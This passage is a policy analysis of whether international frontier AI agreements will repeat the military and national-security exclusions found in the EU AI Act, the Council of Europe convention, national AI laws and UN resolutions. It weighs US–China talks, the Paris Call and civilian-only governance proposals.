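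Much of the disagreement concerned definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other governments wanted to delete it, partly because the word might exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while others thought selecting a target already includes identifying it. A narrower definition would leave more of a country's existing weapons outside any new rules, so even a treaty devoted to military AI would involve a dispute over exclusions.

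In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Others said existing law was sufficient. Because the group works by consensus, a few opponents can block an agreement that most members want. Governments can move the subject to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In May 2025, 96 states attended informal consultations there, but most of them preferred to keep the main talks under the weapons convention.

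Discussions of other military uses of AI are more recent. The Netherlands and South Korea led a General Assembly resolution on them in December 2024, and the secretary-general published a first report in 2025. The Assembly then agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, which is well short of agreeing to negotiate. Outside the UN, summits on responsible military AI have produced voluntary principles. China declined to endorse the outcome of the 2024 summit, and neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit, in February 2026.

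South Korea shows that a government can exclude military AI from one set of rules while working on it in another. The General Assembly adopted the Dutch and Korean resolution two days before Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act. But the separate talks do not yet cover what a frontier agreement would leave out. A general-purpose model that a defence ministry uses to search for weaknesses in foreign software is not an autonomous weapon, and the wider talks on military AI have produced no binding rule for it. For now, negotiators can justify an exclusion by saying that military AI belongs in another forum, even though the talks there have not produced rules to cover what is excluded.

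### Why the exclusions keep returning

One explanation is that drafters borrow from earlier texts. There is good evidence that they do this in general, but little evidence that they borrow the exclusions themselves. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Vietnam's safeguards for high-risk AI drew on EU and South Korean models. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* goes further and says many of the law's concepts were taken from the AI Act. Neither source traces Vietnam's exclusion to a foreign text. The repeated phrase "non-military domain" in UN resolutions is better evidence of copying, because the same diplomats draft each resolution with the previous one in front of them.

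Another explanation is that governments make an exclusion a condition of joining. A state with a large military AI programme may refuse any agreement that covers it, and an agreement without that state may achieve little. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) give an American version of the concern behind such a refusal, arguing that technological dominance is central to US national security and that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up. They also doubt that governments or companies would give inspectors the access to models and data needed to check compliance.

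Their article also shows the limits of this explanation. McBride and Thierer criticised the Biden administration for signing the Council of Europe's convention, although that treaty already excluded both defence and national security. They opposed any binding constraint on the American AI industry, and excluding the Pentagon does not address that objection. In February 2026, the United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel's mandate left out military AI. An exclusion may be necessary to bring some governments in, but it is not always sufficient.

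If Hoxtell's account is right, the EU rather than the United States insisted on the exclusion in the Council of Europe's talks. Forecasters should therefore pay at least as much attention to what European governments will accept as to what the United States and China will.

The remaining explanation is that security ministries can block a text at home before foreign governments see it. France's role in the AI Act fits this, and South Korea provides a more detailed case. In late 2024 a parliamentary subcommittee merged about 19 AI bills into one. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that legislators added the defence and security exclusion during the merger, at the request of the National Intelligence Service. The paper cites no document for the request, and it was written for organisations that opposed the clause, but the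 late addition is consistent with such a request.

Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, objected to the clause when the bill reached the Judiciary Committee that December, two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol briefly imposed martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that he said defining the exclusion by presidential decree amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He asked whether the government could use exempt AI to track legislators, as someone had apparently done during the crisis. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that parliament could pass separate laws on defence if needed. The committee approved the bill the same day.

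Chang and colleagues had proposed that the Act cover defence and security until parliament wrote special rules for them. Parliament instead exempted them from the start, so the agencies have none of the Act's duties until it writes those rules. In January 2026, 33 legislators from both main parties proposed a defence AI law, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026), but the bill appears to leave out intelligence work. Meanwhile, the National Intelligence Service has become the lead coordinating agency for a new government group on AI security, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*.

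The Korean case suggests that an intelligence agency can win an exemption without a formal veto by making a specific request late in the process, when most legislators care more about passing the bill than about the exemption. Such agencies have further opportunities in treaty negotiations, because governments normally consult them before settling a negotiating position and again before ratification.

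### Copying or a shared interest

Several of the exclusions were not independent decisions, which makes the list weaker evidence that future agreements will copy them. EU governments agreed on the AI Act's exclusion and then secured a similar one in the Council of Europe's convention. Italy backed the wide version in the EU talks before adopting its own. The UN resolutions borrow from one another. The American, Korean, Vietnamese and Brazilian exclusions are more independent, although Korea, Vietnam and Brazil drafted their texts when the AI Act was already available as a model.

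Similar clauses can also arise without copying, because few governments want a civilian regulator inspecting their secrets or armed forces. The wording should help show whether a clause was copied. The AI Act has distinctive phrases, such as "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity", and a foreign law that repeated them would probably have copied them. The Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe's convention repeats the second phrase almost exactly. Neither phrase appears in the Korean or Vietnamese clause, and Vietnam's reference to cipher work is clearly domestic in origin.

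The order of adoption is weak evidence of copying. The Korean and Vietnamese clauses did come after the AI Act, but South Korea's data protection law already had an exception for national security analysis, and Brazil's data protection law of 2018 excluded defence and state security. Legislators in both countries therefore had domestic models older than the European one. Korea and Vietnam also did not help negotiate the convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that no state from Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part.

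Drafting records would be the best evidence of whether countries copy the exclusions or adopt them out of a shared interest. A Korean committee paper that set the EU clause beside the proposed one would point to copying, while a letter from the intelligence service with no mention of foreign law would point to a shared interest. An exclusion for military AI in a country without an army would also suggest copying, since the country would have little other reason to include it.

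The Council of Europe's negotiations are the closest thing to an experiment on whether drafters simply copy exclusions. The early drafts had no scope exclusion for national security, and governments added one. If drafters had just kept the text they inherited, the treaty might have ended up without it. Together with the Korean account, this suggests that exclusions more likely exist because governments share an interest in them, though copying probably explains much of their wording.

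How far the forecast extends depends on why the exclusions exist. If they were mostly a drafting habit, a chair could prevent the next one by circulating a better first draft, but the convention's history suggests that this would fail. If they reflect what governments want, they will recur wherever governments want the same thing. A ministry exempt from a rule on recruitment software loses almost nothing when foreign ministries are exempt too. In an agreement to limit frontier AI, an exclusion that freed a government's armed forces would also free its rivals', and none of the laws compared here required a government to weigh that disadvantage.

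## The view that frontier AI agreements would be a different kind of treaty

One argument that frontier AI agreements would break with the existing pattern of national security exemptions is that, in an agreement on dangerous AI, the United States and China would each have to consider what the other gains from an exemption. On this view, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention show only how two European institutions dealt with markets and human rights. Rival powers would be negotiating about security itself, and an agreement that excluded armed forces would leave out much of what each side fears.

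### The argument from limited authority

The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to its members, and the Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from the Council's scope. Officials at both institutions therefore had a legal reason to exempt the military, whatever they thought about military AI.

Two states negotiating with each other have no such gap in their powers. A government that can commit its country to a treaty can also commit its army, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use domestic law to justify breaking that commitment. A treaty that regulated a class of AI models without mentioning armed forces would normally cover the models that armed forces run. A government that wanted an exclusion would have to get the other side to agree to it.

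The argument explains only part of the European record. The Statute does not mention national security, so it cannot explain the convention's security clause. The parliaments of South Korea and Vietnam had no comparable limit on their powers and still exempted both defence and security. Limited authority mostly made the European exclusions easy to defend, because a delegate could cite a founding treaty instead of arguing the merits. An American or Chinese delegate would not have that option.

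The limits on the EU's powers could also affect talks on frontier AI. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU the exclusive right to conclude international agreements that may affect common EU rules, and the AI Act already sets such rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission would therefore probably negotiate any duties on model developers for all 27 members, as it did for the Council of Europe's convention, and would again lack authority over defence. France or Germany could still join in its own right for the military part, as member states do when a treaty covers both EU and national powers. That would slow the negotiations, but it would not force anyone to accept an exclusion.

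### What rivals would want to limit

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes what such an agreement might contain. In its "advanced AI agreements", states accept obligations on the development, capabilities or use of advanced AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little further instruction). Possible terms include limits on agents' ability to break into designated national networks, attack critical infrastructure, support coups or carry out AI research too fast for anyone to control. The paper focuses on agents that states themselves deploy, including for military and intelligence work.

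A military exclusion would remove most of the value of several of these terms. If two governments promised to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids but exempted their armies and intelligence services, the promise would cover only the agencies least likely to break it. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Exempting defence ministries from that ban would likewise remove most of its value.

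An exclusion would weaken other terms less. The limit on runaway AI research is aimed partly at companies, so a version that covered only companies would still have some effect.

*Treaty-Following AI* also identifies the main obstacle: a state may have to reveal secrets to prove that it is complying. Its solution is to build agents that follow their government's instructions except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Inspectors would then have less need to read every order given to an agent. They would still have to confirm that the agent an army uses is the one built to obey the treaty, and an army may be reluctant to let a rival check. Security officials understand this problem better than trade or human rights lawyers do, but that could just as easily lead them to ask for an exclusion as to open their systems.

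### The United States and China

The two leading AI powers have discussed military AI at the highest level. After President Biden met President Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had agreed humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both called for prudence in developing military AI. The agreement required little change from the United States, because Biden's framework for security agencies had required a human "in the loop" for such decisions since the previous month. It also didn't limit the AI systems that might advise the person making the decision.

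In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage limits the talks to the "non-military domain", the phrase both countries used in their UN resolutions, but neither includes a promise to discuss military systems.

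The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue, since a government might have to use it to admit that one of its own systems had gone wrong. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If an agent that the Chinese military had built for cyber operations accidentally spread into American hospitals, the published wording would let Beijing report it but would not clearly require it to. Governments could create a military exclusion in practice by never using the channel for military incidents.

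Berkowitz also reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had focused on creating the channel in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. His role doesn't fit well with the prediction that security officials would negotiate a frontier agreement, although an official from the National Security Council had jointly led the American delegation at the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. A finance minister can still bargain over security, and the Pentagon would presumably see any serious text before the president agreed to it. The prediction is therefore safer as a claim about the subject of the talks than as a claim about who would conduct them.

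The boldest reported commitment came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions" and adds that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

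The version covering any military decision would apply to a drone that chooses its own targets, while the version covering the launch of major operations would be satisfied once a general had ordered the attack, however many targets the software then picked. The second version would hardly change current US practice, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgement over the use of force.

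No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase could refer to civilian systems, military ones or both. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The Lima promise was narrower, but both governments put it in writing, while the Shenzhen one rests on a television interview with one side's finance minister.

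Even with these weaknesses, the talks are evidence against the forecast that frontier AI agreements will simply copy existing national security exemptions. The two governments that would matter most in a frontier agreement discussed military AI directly instead of leaving it to another forum, and they reportedly agreed twice on the role of people in decisions to use force. But they have not agreed on which models an army may train, who should test them or what an army must do if a model behaves dangerously. A frontier AI agreement would have to deal with those questions, and governments can promise to keep a human in charge without answering any of them.

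### The Paris Call

Wider groups of states have come closer to rules on the models themselves. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, commits governments and companies to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron put the totals at 18 national leaders and 11 leaders from AI companies.

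The Call does not mention military, defence or national security uses and has no exclusion for them. It addresses dangers that security ministries care about, such as the misuse of models for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. Read literally, its passages on sharing information about serious incidents could apply to an accident in a military system.

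This silence is striking because France led the campaign for a wide exclusion in the AI Act. It does not show that France has changed its mind, because the Call is a political declaration with no legal force, so the French army had little to fear from it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was weak, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. But this weakness cannot fully explain the silence, since the General Assembly's AI resolutions are not binding either, and their drafters still took care to limit them to non-military AI.

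Some of the Call's wording may also make an exclusion unnecessary. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For France, Finland and the Netherlands, the main such standards are in the AI Act, which already exempts military systems. A government could therefore endorse the Call and keep its domestic exclusion without restating it in the Call. The promise to publish model evaluation results covers only "non-sensitive" findings, which further protects security agencies.

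The shutdown commitment raises a similar point. Developers promise to build in ways to stop model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. A copy that an army runs on its own classified network is probably not within the developer's control. Without that qualifier, American signatories might have had trouble meeting both this commitment and NSPM-11, which requires the Pentagon to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system its personnel depend on. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has signed the Call, so the text isn't evidence of what either would accept.

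### The United Nations

The Security Council is the clearest example of an institution whose mandate favours covering security. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France, which held the presidency, justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous dual-use knowledge easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. France said this brings AI within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. Diplomats had to present AI as a security problem to discuss it in the Security Council at all, whereas in Strasbourg they could use the Council of Europe's mandate to keep defence out.

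The meeting also showed how far the Council is from an agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so its full authority over the subject is of limited use if either of them does not want it to make rules.

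António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a broader proposal on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor and the member states would have to do most of the work on it.

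He did not propose a military exclusion. In a speech to the Security Council the next day, he described AI-enabled targeting, warned against connecting AI to nuclear command systems and said that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. But Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows that he also kept frontier models and autonomous weapons in separate processes. He wanted to build cooperation on frontier models through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandates cover only non-military AI. He repeated his call for a separate binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

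If governments followed this plan, the framework would probably leave out military AI even if its text never said so, because the bodies preparing it could not study military systems. The separate treaty would cover only weapons, so other military uses of AI would still be left out. The secretary-general's proposal therefore supports the forecast that exclusions will recur more than it supports the view that frontier agreements will be different.

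Nobody has yet tried to negotiate the kind of agreement this view predicts, in which rival states accept duties on frontier models that cover their armed forces. The American and Chinese leaders have talked about military AI but have not agreed on rules for models. The states and companies behind the Paris Call want common methods for evaluating models, but neither the United States nor China has joined them, and the text does not deal with armed forces.

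### The American counterexample

The United States is the hardest case for the argument from limited authority. The president directs both the civilian agencies and the armed forces, so no legal limit like those in the EU's treaties or the Council of Europe's Statute prevented a single set of rules for both. Biden and Trump still left national security systems out of the civilian rules, and Congress had required only part of that exclusion. If a government with full authority exempts its security agencies from its own rules, one might expect it to seek the same exemption when it negotiates with China.

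American policy on frontier models has since followed the same course. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order also sets up a voluntary process for developers to submit those models for government review before public release. A model that the agency trained for its own use and never released would fall outside that process. Security officials now have a central role in frontier AI policy, as the view predicts, but their role is to examine models developed by others.

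The best reply is that rules a state makes for itself serve different interests from limits it exchanges with a rival. If the White House exempts the Pentagon from a testing requirement, the Pentagon gains speed and secrecy without freeing the Chinese military from anything. An exemption in a treaty between rivals would apply to both militaries, so each state would have to accept the other's freedom to get its own.

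Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values its own military's freedom to develop AI at 3 and would gain 5 if its rival's military accepted the same limits. Under a domestic rule that bound only its own military, it would lose 3 and gain nothing, so it would exempt its military. Under a mutual limit, it would lose 3 but gain 5 if the rival complied. If the chance of compliance is *p*, the expected net gain is 5*p* − 3, so the government would accept the limit only if it thought *p* was above 60 percent. The same government could thus exempt its military at home and include it in a treaty without contradicting itself.

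There is some evidence that American officials have reasoned this way. If Hoxtell's account of the Council of Europe talks is right, the Biden administration wanted the convention to bind security agencies, partly with China in mind, while exempting its own agencies from the civilian rules at home. The convention's duties are fairly weak, but this is the closest available case of one government taking both positions.

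The reply can fail if a government would choose different numbers. A government that doubts it could catch a rival cheating will put *p* well below 60 percent. One that expects to stay ahead may value its own freedom at more than 5, and should then refuse even a treaty that everyone obeys. Bessent came close to this second position after Shenzhen, when he argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that aim and the agreement on human involvement, and there may be none, because a promise to keep a person involved, unlike a limit on the models themselves, does not slow anyone down.

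The reply works best for a small agreement about what each side fears from the other, such as AI-assisted attacks on nuclear command systems. It is much weaker for a broad agreement on how companies test and release models. Under such an agreement, governments would mainly be regulating their own industries, as they do in domestic law, and each could exempt its security agencies without losing the benefit it wanted from the rest of the agreement.

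## The view that a civilian-only agreement is the right design

Some researchers recommend leaving armed forces out of a frontier AI agreement. They see the exemption as a way to get rules for most frontier AI into force without waiting for rival states to agree on military AI.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, is the fullest version of this view. Most of its twelve authors worked at universities or research institutes, but two worked at Microsoft, which would have been subject to the rules the paper proposed.

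### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that met them. Its staff would check whether a country had written the standards into law and could enforce them, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national regulators. They would not normally inspect companies, but a country without the means to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor them on its behalf.

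National regulators would handle the details through licensing. A company would need a licence to develop or release any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed threshold is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Companies that train such models would also need a separate licence to operate, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a company that avoided the regulator would struggle to find anywhere to train its model.

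Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. States are often slow to punish a treaty violator because each would rather leave the burden to others. With the bans already in national law, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to cooperate to prevent it. The authors concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could fail if one major market left.

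Their definition of civilian AI excludes only systems that a state builds under its own "direct authority" for sensitive work such as defence or intelligence. In the running example, the company's general-purpose model would stay under the standards after the defence ministry bought it, because the company built it on its own account. Only the ministry's fine-tuned version would be exempt. But they also write that the line between civilian and military AI depends on the "application context of the technology", which could exempt the ministry's copy from the moment of sale. The proposal works better with the first definition, because most of the proposed standards apply to training and release.

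### Why they left military AI out

Trager and colleagues called the regulation of military AI urgent and wanted governments to pursue it in parallel with civilian regulation. They warned that military competition can be fiercer than commercial competition and can push states into greater risks. In a footnote to a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that they excluded military and intelligence systems because they expected these systems to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

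They wanted to start with civilian AI mainly because companies were building almost all of the most advanced models. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. Later events support this part of their case. By May 2026 the Pentagon was getting frontier models for its classified networks from eight commercial suppliers, so rules on civilian developers would have covered the development of much of the AI it used.

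The figures show where models come from, but not where they could do the most harm. The paper notes that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities. A model of ordinary ability could do more damage inside a nuclear command system than a more capable one could in a bank. The paper responds that military technology usually depends on civilian technology and supply chains, so civilian safety rules would indirectly make military systems more reliable. It adds that, at the least, people would expect military AI to meet the civilian standard.

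Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon are a partial test of that reply. According to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, the Pentagon accepted the company's limits on the use of Claude in July 2025 but sought to remove them in early 2026. A developer's limits did apply to a military customer, but they were in dispute within months. Safety work done before a sale should last longer because a buyer cannot undo the testing, although it can still train the safeguards out of its own copy.

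Some researchers want a stricter separation, which would weaken the reply further. *Mind the Gap* (2024) examines commercial models that armed forces adapt for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It suggests that governments may need to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). If they did, military systems would no longer benefit from civilian safety rules.

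### Joining sooner, and the promise of separate rules

The claim that states would join a civilian agreement sooner is based on the slow progress of arms control, and the talks on autonomous weapons are a recent example. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what should follow these long-running talks. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The parties promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding its legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian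 opposition. A frontier AI agreement that depended on settling these questions would have made little progress.

There is much less evidence that removing military AI makes the remaining negotiations quick. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure of the proposed organisation within six months of the AI safety summit planned for late 2023, but three years later it does not exist. The Council of Europe's convention excludes defence and exempts national security, yet by October 2026 it had one ratification. Governments have other reasons to avoid binding AI rules, including the fear of burdening their own companies.

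The deadlock in Geneva also weakens the promise that other forums will deal with military AI. Proponents can point out that governments agree the law of armed conflict already applies, but governments disagree about what it requires. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider human control and judgement an implicit requirement of that law, while the United States considers them useful guidance on how to comply with it. Even if Austria's view prevailed, the law of armed conflict mostly governs how states fight. It would not require an army to protect a powerful model from theft or to stop training one that its engineers could not control.

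States could bypass the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues point to the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing governments concluded outside the UN without needing unanimous support. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and a treaty on military AI without them would leave out the armed forces that matter most.

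*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes a separate agreement to limit the computation used for military systems. Such limits are contentious for general-purpose AI because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competition. The paper hypothesises that they would be easier to justify for military AI because computation would track particular risks more closely there. It also calls for several parties to verify compliance, which could mean inspecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), code, training data and logs. Few armies would willingly show these to a rival. Separate civilian and military treaties might still be better than none, but the military treaty would have to solve verification, which is the hardest problem.

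### Keeping inspectors out of secret sites

A civilian agreement would have less need to solve that problem, because its inspectors would not have to enter military bases or read classified code. Trager and colleagues also wanted to protect commercial secrets. They proposed that national regulators act as a "firewall", examining companies at home and passing only limited information to the international organisation. They accepted that this would not always work. For example, a country might not want to reveal a new training method that let developers do the same work with a tenth of the computation, even if international regulators needed to know about it to set a sensible threshold.

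*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the concern about military sites. It warns that inspecting AI data centres, and tracking computing power generally, may be much harder if the data centres are part of military installations, because sensitive information could leak. It lists keeping data centres separate from military installations as a way to make verification easier. These claims rest on reasoning, since nobody has yet inspected AI data centres under a treaty.

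In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to detect cheating. Armed forces and industry also use AI so widely that the same access would expose many other secrets. Nuclear power is different because an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe draw on their comparison of weapon technologies over 150 years, so their idea has more historical support than most claims in this debate.

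Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is more optimistic about inspection. It proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National safety institutes would first test models and share their methods. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin monitoring compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. Unlike the organisation Trager and colleagues proposed, the agency would monitor companies and facilities as well as national regulations.

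Belfield's agency would build up from civilian oversight, but he does not limit its purpose to civilian AI. The atomic agency's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield replaces this with a mandate to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way, and that wording could also cover an army's model.

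Vaynman and Volpe call the atomic agency model "fundamentally flawed" for the general AI models that other systems build on. Belfield argues that although a trained model is just software, training one takes huge, visible facilities. He estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power. Inspectors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and learn from the response time whether each was busy, without seeing what it was computing.

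Both positions have merit because they concern different rules. Monitoring power use and checking chips can help show that someone is running a very large computation, which may be enough to enforce a limit on size. But a civilian-only agreement has to distinguish a model meant for a hospital from one meant for an army, and these methods cannot do that.

### Reaching developers through markets

Companies need customers, chips and investors, so governments can influence them through trade in a way that would not work on an intelligence agency. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publicly lists countries whose defences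 are weak. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that countries will change their rules to keep access to markets, though Trager and colleagues note that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

Belfield would use chips as the incentive. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use equipment covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement, at least while frontier models depend on huge numbers of the best chips. Belfield accepts that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites,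 would weaken his case.

Companies might support such rules. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the American chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave it a strong reason to take part. They expect AI companies to make similar calculations, partly because governments are large customers.

However, market pressure has political drawbacks. In June 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, which Fried says shocked Europe. The episode shows that a government can quickly restrict foreign access to a commercial model. It may also make other countries wary of a certification system that the United States could dominate.

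Import bans would have little effect on a ministry that trains its own model, since it has nothing to sell. Chip controls could restrict it, but an agreement that exempted military AI would probably also exempt military chip purchases. The market argument therefore only weakly supports exempting militaries, though it is a good reason to regulate companies through trade.

### Relabelling, and the "AI cartel"

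An exemption for military AI gives governments a reason to relabel projects as military, and stricter standards would strengthen that reason. Under the definition that Trager and colleagues use, a state could remove a laboratory's next model from the standards by bringing it under direct state authority and declaring a defence purpose.

Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) offers a way to think about how hard such a move would be to detect. Suppose an improvement of *x* percent in civilian models leads to an improvement of *y* percent in military capability. If the ratio *y*/*x* is close to 1, the two sectors are hard to tell apart. For example, if a hypothetical 10 percent civilian advance produced a 9 percent military advance, the ratio would be 0.9, and a government could present almost any research as belonging to either side. Hickey expects civilian and military models to be most alike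 in scientific, engineering and military research.

The physical separation between civilian and military AI is also weakening. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, concedes that its own plan for governing AI, like most others, assumes that AI infrastructure stays civilian, identifiable and stable. It reports that military operations have since drawn in commercial cloud services and large data centres. This also endangers civilians. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) explains that under the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that served both an army and a hospital might therefore lose its protection. The paper calls for institutional boundaries between civilian and military AI. The danger to civilians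 is a good reason to separate the two, but it does not justify leaving military AI unregulated.

A defender of the exemption could reply that relabelling a model as a state defence project is expensive, because the company would lose civilian revenue and would need a licence before releasing the model commercially. That is plausible while frontier models depend on commercial income, but the expense would not deter a government willing to pay all of it.

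Vaynman and Volpe propose making the boundary between military and civilian AI visible through an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would agree to mark their military AI. Members could put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on distinctive chips, or develop them on networks cut off from civilian ones. They would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the leading powers would benefit because visible military strength deters rivals and keeps later limits possible.

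The best historical example for this view is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they kept missiles in hardened underground silos, while space launchers stayed above ground. This shows that deliberate choices can separate two uses of one technology. But the superpowers moved their missiles to protect them from attack, not to help inspectors, and a silo is much harder to hide or copy than software.

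The cartel is also less of an exemption than it appears in this debate, because its members would accept regular audits of military AI systems and monitoring of the places where engineers develop them. It therefore supports the claim that civilian and military AI need different rules, but it gives up the advantage of keeping inspectors away from secret work.

Vaynman and Volpe say their plan can survive cheating only if any secret lead is short-lived and the advantage from cheating is small. They assume that rivals will reach major advances at about the same time and that companies will keep publicising their breakthroughs. If one country could gain a decisive military advantage from a hidden model, the cartel would probably fail. A plain military exemption would also be most dangerous in that situation, because it would allow the country to build the model legally.

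## The view that limits on frontier AI must bind militaries too

Under a civilian-only agreement, a government could lawfully build for its army the same model it forbade companies to build. Opponents of any military exemption think this would defeat the agreement's purpose. In their view, a model that escapes human control or helps someone kill millions of people is dangerous because of what it can do, and is just as dangerous when a defence ministry trains it for a good reason.

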